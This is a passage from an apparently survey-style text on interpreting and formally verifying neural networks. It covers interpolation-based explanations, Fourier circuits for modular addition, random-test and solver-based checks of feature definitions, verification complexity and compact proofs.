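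More recent work uses Craig's theorem without probabilities. In *Using Craig Interpolation for Explanation of Neural Networks*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues describe "space explanations", formulas that guarantee a certain classification for every input that satisfies them. To find one, they start with a single input. A solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true, proves that this input, the network's equations and a different classification are inconsistent. An interpolation algorithm then extracts a more general condition from the proof. According to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), generalising only part of an explanation can capture how a few chosen inputs relate to one another.

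These formulas describe inputs because the two sides of the contradiction share only the input variables. If we moved the first few layers' equations to the same side as the input, the two sides would share only hidden activations, and the same method would give a formula over those activations.

The main obstacle has been depth, since every ReLU neuron doubles the number of cases the solver may have to consider. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of cases by fixing some neurons in the state, active or inactive, that those neurons have on the chosen input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x1 + x3). On the input (1, 1, 3) the sum is 5, so they replace the ReLU with 2x1 + x3 and add the condition 2x1 + x3 > 0 to the explanation. On (0, 2, 0) the sum is 0, so they set the activation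 to 0 and add 2x1 + x3 ≤ 0. The added conditions keep the explanation valid for the original network.

Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. On networks that predict the risk of a heart attack, the earlier method never finished beyond four layers. Up to that depth, the explanations found by fixing every neuron covered at least as much as those from a method that encoded the whole network and only suggested which case to try first. But the formulas can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for those of an older tool that treats each input feature separately. To use such a formula, a person needs another program to draw it or find examples that satisfy it.

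They also used a different method to look for formulas over hidden layers. It treats the layers as successive moments in time and searches for a statement about the neurons that is true of the chosen input, stays true from each layer to the next, and guarantees the classification at the end. The program generates candidate statements from templates such as "at layer ℓ, neuron i is at most c" and checks them. It solved problems on two small medical datasets when every neuron was fixed, but mostly ran out of time when neurons were not fixed. It failed on every image dataset. McMillan's earlier formulas use much the same simple language of thresholds on single neurons, but they come without a guarantee.

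### Modular addition

Researchers have gone much further in defining what small networks compute when they do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around a circle. In addition modulo 11, for example, we subtract 11 from any sum of 11 or more, so 7 + 8 = 4. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on such tasks use a form of the discrete Fourier transform, which represents numbers by angles.

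With w = 360°/11, each number a becomes the angle wa, and the network stores its cosine and sine. It can then combine two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For 7 + 8, the answer 4 scores 1, while 3 and 5 score 0.84.

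The identity requires multiplication, which a ReLU layer cannot do directly. Researchers first tested every possible pair of numbers (113² = 12,769 pairs for a modulus of 113) and confirmed that products of cosines and sines explained the layer's output well. This check showed that the formula was correct, but it treated the layer as a table of inputs and outputs and did not explain how the layer multiplied. A later hypothesis was that the layer used the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with straight-line pieces in place of the squares.

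The account that researchers eventually reached describes the layer as approximating an integral. In the simplest version, each neuron has its own angle φ, called its phase, and adds cos(wa + φ) to cos(wb + φ). By another trigonometric identity, the sum is

2cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron, so for now we can leave it out. The neuron applies ReLU and adds the result to the score for c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). If there were a neuron for every phase, the total would be the integral, around the full circle, of

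ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ),

which equals (2/3)cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the score we wanted, and no neuron had to multiply two activations.

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it computes a sum that only approximates the integral. For 16 neurons with evenly spaced phases, the error is provably at most 4% of the highest score. The right answer modulo 11 therefore gets at least 96% of that score and every other answer gets at most 88%, so the layer is right on all 121 pairs. The factor we left out shrinks the scores for some pairs, but it scales the scores of all 11 answers equally and is never zero when the modulus is odd.

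With a modulus of 113, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, and an error of 4% could easily change the result. A network can deal with this by using several values of w, since a wrong answer that scores almost 1 for one of them will usually score much less for another. Trained networks also have unevenly spaced phases. The integral leaves out the effect of both the gaps and the unevenness, which someone has to measure or bound for each network. The integral still explains why the layer works, which the table did not.

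### Boolean feature channels

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) read definitions from a network's weights without looking at activations. Their networks compute logical formulas over inputs that are 0 or 1. A ReLU neuron can compute "x3 and x11" as ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. A network may compute this on several neurons, and the paper calls that set of neurons the feature's code.

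One of Adler and colleagues' networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned from 30,000 random examples to detect whether both inputs were on in at least one of eight pairs. After training, the code for the pair (x3, x11) was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while the code for (x9, x13) was neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 was in the codes for four pairs. The network had enough hidden neurons to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find overlapping codes because many more solutions have them.

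The codes suggest defining "x3 and x11 are both on" over the hidden layer as "all six neurons in their code are active". If x3 and x4 are on instead, the evidence is much weaker because their codes share only neurons 0 and 4. Another neuron, which counts against a positive answer, then cancels most of the remaining evidence. The definition is still approximate, because several other pairs might together activate the same six neurons.

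To recover the whole formula, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and paired each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. They did this for ten random formulas at each combination of network size and training-set size. When a network had enough training data to make few errors on new examples, the method almost always found every pair. The recovered formula is then the one that generated the training data, so it matches the network's output wherever that output is correct but does not predict the network's mistakes.

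The simple matching rule relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs, and most of the evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer. Such networks were tested with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, on 32 inputs and conditions that each involved four of them. Training errors began to appear when the number of conditions reached the number of hidden neurons. Beyond that point the codes no longer fit into the layer, and the network does not seem to learn another way to compute the formula. Definitions in terms of codes may therefore become less accurate when a network is close to its capacity.

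### Replacing representations with an equation

Logical formulas of this kind don't cover cases where order matters. If a network represented a sentence by adding a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks instead combine each word or symbol, called a filler, with a role such as subject or object. Their equation for the representation is

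W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and Σ adds up the results for all the pairs. W then stretches and rotates the total, and b shifts it. For example, let the letters A and C be the numbers 1 and 3, let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and leave out W and b. The sequence CA becomes 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3).

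This equation gives activations in terms of symbols, but an explicit definition has to give the feature in terms of activations. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others and W loses no information, we can reverse the equation with a linear calculation that recovers the filler in each role. In the example, "the first letter is C" is true when the first coordinate is 3.

McCoy and colleagues choose the roles in advance and then train the rest of the equation to match a network's vectors. To test the equation, they put its vectors into the network and check whether the network still gives the right answer. They began with networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. A scheme that gave each letter's position from both ends worked best. In recurrent networks that reversed lists, the lowest accuracy in ten repetitions was 99.98%. Across all the tasks and types of network,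 the lowest average was 97.3%. When every letter had the same role, the equation did badly, as expected if the networks represent order.

They then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three kinds of grammatical change. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of each prompt at all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed close to its original level on all six, and the largest drop was 2.36%, on arithmetic.

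The equation also predicted the effects of interventions. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the equation's vector for 3 in its role and adding the one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Interventions of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time, and those that moved an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject succeeded 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of intervention was 90.3%.

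These scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the model made the same mistakes as before. This matters most for syllogisms, where the original model was right only 76% of the time, because an equation could match that figure while getting different questions wrong. In a related experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop after it. On complex sentences, the decoders did better with the equation's vectors than with the real ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the model follows the equation imperfectly and that the equation removes the noise. If so, a monitor based on the equation could be wrong about the model in the cases where noise affects the model's output.

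A good match also doesn't identify the roles uniquely. Positions counted from both ends include positions counted from the left, so an equation that uses both could perfectly match a network that counts only from the left. The researchers were testing whether any equation of this form fits, and they left the search for the simplest one to later work. The equation is also longer than it looks. With fillers and roles of only ten numbers each, W would need 160,000 entries for a representation of 1,600 numbers, the smallest size among the seven language models they studied.

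The equation has so many adjustable numbers that it might have memorised a vector for each pair of filler and role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs during fitting, such as C in third position. In most cases the equation still predicted the vectors for lists with several withheld pairs far better than memorisation would allow. However, it describes only the finished vectors, not how the network's layers produce them.

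## Checking a proposed definition

We can check a proposed definition of a feature such as "this text is in French" by comparing the formula's values with labels that people have given the texts. A feature known only by its causal role, such as a running total inside a language model, has no such labels, so we can check its definition only against the causal specification. We replace the feature's name in the specification with the formula and check whether every condition still holds.

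For the running-total network, suppose someone proposes that F is h1 and G is zero. Two of the four conditions in the repaired specification hold, since F + G is the output and G doesn't change with x1 or x2. The other two fail because h1 includes x3. F changes when only x3 changes, and it is 4 on the input (0, 0, 4), although it should be zero whenever x1 and x2 are. Comparing only outputs would not reveal either failure.

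With F = (h1 + h2)/2 and G = (h1 − h2)/2, all four conditions hold. We also know that only one F satisfies them, so the formula defines the running total. Without the proof of uniqueness, the check would show only that the formula gives a feature that meets the conditions, and other features might meet them too. For example, (h1 + h2)/2 + 1 also satisfies the original specification, which had no condition about zero.

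A specification that mentions only inputs and outputs is easier to satisfy than one that also covers intermediate values. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. Joshi and colleagues recommend naming the quantity that would answer the question before choosing a test. For instance, a probe's accuracy does not establish a feature's causal role.

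### Random tests

Most checks of trained networks use sampled inputs. One test sets the component that is supposed to carry the feature to the value the formula gives. Another swaps that value between two runs, as in an interchange intervention. In both cases, we compare the network's output with the output the specification predicts.

Suppose a formula passes all 3,000 of a set of random tests. If it failed in a proportion p of all cases, the chance of passing every test would be (1 − p)^3000, which is about 4.97% for p = 0.1%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million needs about three million tests. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

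These tests have to be new. If we try 100 formulas that each fail in 0.1% of cases, about five will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, so the bound does not apply to a formula that we chose because it passed those tests.

Even a valid bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Take the network with output ReLU(h1 − 10) and x3 between 0 and 1, and suppose the running total is above 9 on only one run in 100,000. The formula F = 0 then predicts the correct output, zero, on all the other runs, so it passes 3,000 random tests at least 97% of the time. The bound is correct, because the failure rate is below 0.1%, but the formula is useless for a monitor meant to catch large totals. We could test 3,000 runs with large totals instead, but only if we knew in advance that large totals mattered and how to produce them.

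The same limit applies to interventions. Swapping values between ordinary runs puts only ordinary values into the network. If we set the running total to 50 and no ordinary run reaches 50, we are sampling from a different distribution, where the formula may fail at a quite different rate. The failure rate may also differ on jailbreak prompts, since people don't choose them at random.

### Testing each step

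In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) use random tests to check an explanation one step at a time. They divide a network into steps and write a program with the same number of steps. For each step, a function α maps the activations to the program's values, and a function γ maps those values back to activations. In the running-total network, α would consist of the formulas for S and T, and γ would be h1 = S + T and h2 = S − T. An explicit definition of a feature is therefore part of α.

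The program must satisfy four axioms:

1. Running the network up to a given step and applying α gives the same values as running the program up to that step.
2. Running one step of the network and then applying α gives the same values as applying α first and then running the program's version of the step.
3. Running the program up to a given step, applying γ and running the rest of the network gives the network's usual output.
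4. Replacing a single step of the network with the program's version, with α before it and γ after it, also gives the usual output.

Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on random inputs. The second and fourth axioms test each step separately, so small errors can add up. If ten steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, as many as half of the inputs could have an error at some step. The first two axioms compare internal values, which interchange intervention accuracy does not directly test.

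Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The transformer is given ten clauses such as "x0 or not x3", with up to five variables, and has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76% of test problems. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the text into a list of clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer then check different assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of them is active.

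For the first layer, the program and the network agreed on all 80,000 test problems, which gives ε = 0.0000374, or about 3/80,000. This comparison treats "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If the order has to match, ε rises to 0.849.

The 34 neurons were harder to describe. One version of the program gives each neuron a list of assignments, and the neuron should be active if any of them satisfies the clauses. Another version uses decision trees, which can also express rules such as one assignment satisfying the clauses while another does not. The table gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each error rate.

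| What the test compares | Decision trees | Lists of assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| The final answer, when the program sets the neurons | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The lists described the neurons less accurately but preserved the network's answers better. A researcher who tested only outputs would have preferred the worse description. (The first row counts a problem as an error if even one neuron is wrong, so the definitions of individual neurons may be more accurate than it suggests.)

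The second row also depends on how γ sets the neurons. α counts a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the error rates in the second row rise to 24.9% and 13.5%.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the angle-based account of modular addition. No test failed when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead required the second step's values to match after rounding to one decimal place, ε was 1. A claim that a formula gives the right value must therefore specify how close the value has to be, and for what purpose.

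### Descriptions in words

Researchers often describe a feature in words and score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a score does not confirm the feature's causal role, and that even random structure can score highly.

A stricter test uses the description to create new inputs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, studied neurons near the end of image classifiers. They kept neurons that responded much more strongly to some images than to a typical one. For each neuron, they grouped the 20 images that activated it most by similarity. A model that compares pictures with text then matched each group to phrases from a fixed list. To test a phrase, they gave it to an image generator and counted how many of the generated pictures activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary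 images do.

For one neuron, the phrases "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed to fit the original images, but only 26% of the generated pictures of beards activated it strongly, compared with 98% of the pictures of curly coats. Ji and colleagues discarded every phrase that scored below the original average. For the classifier ResNet-50, the phrases they kept had an average success rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for those from the best earlier method. Without this step, the average was 72.9%, which is a fairer measure of how well a newly proposed phrase predicts activations. The method did less well on a classifier trained on aerial photographs, which look unlike the generator's pictures.

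The test checks only whether images that fit the description activate the neuron, so a description can pass even if it is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to curly fur of any kind, and one in ten of the images that activate it shows a poodle. "Poodle" might then score 100% while missing nine-tenths of the activations. Finding this error would require checking whether the description fits the images that activate the neuron. Neither check tests how the neuron affects the output. Ji and colleagues did ablate a few neurons. When they ablated one that responded to cats' eyes, the classifier mainly became worse at recognising cats.

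### Proof by cases

A proof covers every input, including rare ones. If a network uses only ReLUs and weighted sums, and the proposed formula uses only weighted sums and thresholds, a solver can look for a proof. We give it the equations for the network, the formula and the negation of the condition we want to check. If no input satisfies all of these, the condition always holds. Otherwise, the solver finds a counterexample.

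Take the network with output ReLU(h1 − 10) again and let G be x3. We want to know whether F = (h1 + h2)/2 satisfies

ReLU(F + x3 − 10) = ReLU(h1 − 10).

Each of the two ReLUs can be active or inactive, so there are four cases, and each is a set of linear equations and inequalities. In all four cases, the network's equations give F + x3 = h1.

| Left ReLU | Right ReLU | Can the two sides differ? |
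|---|---|---|
| active | active | No, since F + x3 − 10 = h1 − 10 |
| inactive | inactive | No, since both sides are zero |
| active | inactive | This case is impossible, since F + x3 = h1 |
| inactive | active | This case is impossible, since F + x3 = h1 |

The condition therefore holds for every input. The formula F = 0 usually passed 3,000 random tests, but a solver could produce the input (12, 0, 0), on which the output is 2 and the formula predicts zero.

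To check that F depends only on x1 and x2, the solver must compare two runs, so it needs two copies of the network's equations. The copies share x1 and x2 but may differ in x3. F is x1 + x2 in both copies, so its value cannot differ. Until recently, the standard file format for these problems could not express a comparison between two runs of one network. A new version released this year can, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

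We can cover interventions by letting the hidden activations take any values, including values that no input produces. In the original running-total network, raising S by one while T stays fixed always raises the output by one. In the network with the extra ReLU, a solver would find a counterexample such as S = 3 and T = 0.5, where the output is zero both before and after the change.

A proof of this kind still does not establish uniqueness. The alternative F that equals the running total above 9 and is zero elsewhere also satisfies the specification, and a solver would confirm that too.

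### Complexity and decidability

Checking a network with n ReLUs may require 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means we can quickly confirm a counterexample once we have it, but every known method may take exponential time to find one or to prove that none exists. The problem is hard mainly because ReLU neurons can act as logic gates, so a network can encode any question about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

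Most networks are easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' solver lets some ReLU equations fail at first, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when the repairs don't work. They tested it on 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. For instance, they proved that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course. Newer solvers also save time by first calculating how large each neuron's input can be. If x1 + x2 is at most 8 and x3 is at most 1, then h1 is at most 9, so ReLU(h1 − 10) is inactive and the solver doesn't need to split it into cases.

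A formula that multiplies activations involves more than linear inequalities. Alfred Tarski proved that a single procedure can decide any first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. In principle, we can therefore always decide whether such a formula satisfies a first-order specification in a ReLU network, but the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

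Transformers also use the exponential function, and nobody knows whether a procedure like Tarski's exists for the real numbers with exponentials. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim about numbers and their exponentials, is true. The conjecture would imply, for example, that no nontrivial polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients connects e and e^e. Adding the exponential keeps the real numbers o-minimal, but o-minimality alone does not provide a decision procedure.

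Exact equality is difficult to check because calculating both sides of an equation to more and more decimal places will eventually reveal any difference between them, but will never prove that there is none. It is easier to check that the two sides differ by less than 0.01 on a bounded region, because a good enough approximation will show whether they do, unless the largest difference is exactly 0.01.

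Most solvers work with real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues describe how this caused trouble in the competition, which used to accept counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small amount. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. A monitor needs a similar rule for activations very close to its threshold.

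### The size of network that solvers can handle

The networks in the previous year's competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them kept them small so that they would be worth attempting. Even for these, the task was only to show that a classification stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255. A network's inclusion also doesn't mean that any tool solved all of its problems.

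GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a black-box method may have to try every sequence up to the chosen length. A proof about language therefore has to use the model's structure or restrict its inputs to a set with a short description.

Within these limits, researchers have used solvers to show how unreliable samples can be. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for small circuits in image classifiers that give nearly the same output as the whole network, a large-scale version of a "depends only on" condition. They removed one part of the network at a time and left it out if the output stayed within a fixed tolerance. One version of the method checked this on sampled images, while the other proved it for every image in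 a small region around them. They then tested whether the circuits from the first version also worked throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled circuits that worked throughout | Average time with samples | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
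| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

Every circuit from the second version worked throughout its region, and these circuits were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues also let the activations outside the circuit vary, instead of setting them to zero or to an average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that worked under zeroing or averaging still worked for every activation the region could produce. Proving took thousands of times longer than sampling even on these small networks, so this approach is not yet practical for a large language model.

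Another option is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, trained a model about the size of GPT-2 small with simpler activation and attention functions, then removed its normalisation layers. He also replaced some attention heads with short programs. A circuit with three connections for choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark gave the same answer as a symbolic rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. A solver checked this and three other properties in 67 seconds.

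One of these was that the answer stays the same when every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. Because the last step of the modified model is linear, this comes down to one inequality for each prompt:

lead of the correct mark > 0.01 × Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|.

Here u and v are the output weights for the two marks. The inequality covers infinitely many changes to the activations, more than any number of test runs could check.

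Somani stresses that the proofs apply only to the modified model and these prompts. On a very similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. He also found that agreement between a program and a model can be misleading. When he put correct programs into a small model and retrained it, the model recovered its accuracy by computing the answer elsewhere and did not rely on the programs. He therefore also checks that removing each connection changes the circuit's answer on at least one prompt.

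### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of a network to shorten proofs about it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies the numbers it attends to. This suggests that the hardest inputs are those in which the other three numbers are all one below the largest. On (8, 9, 8, 8), for example, the 9 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. Only about one random sequence in 67,000 is of this kind, so 3,000 random tests would probably not include any.

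There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The other proofs in the table avoid running every input, and each uses more of the explanation than the one before. The second divides the network into three separate paths and considers only sequences with at most three different numbers. The third also uses the explanation of what each path does.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
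|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Divide the network into paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because we have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The weights contain many small irregularities that look like noise. They do little harm when the network runs, but unless we know how they combine, we have to allow for all of them pushing the output towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs, since these worst-case errors can grow quickly from one component to the next.

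*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations with compact proofs, using the proof's length to measure simplicity and the strength of its guarantee to measure accuracy. We need both measures because running the network on every input gives the strongest guarantee without explaining anything. The grade is only indirect evidence about the definition of a single feature, because the proof is about how often the network answers correctly. A weak guarantee may result from noise elsewhere in the network, and two different definitions could lead to equally good proofs.
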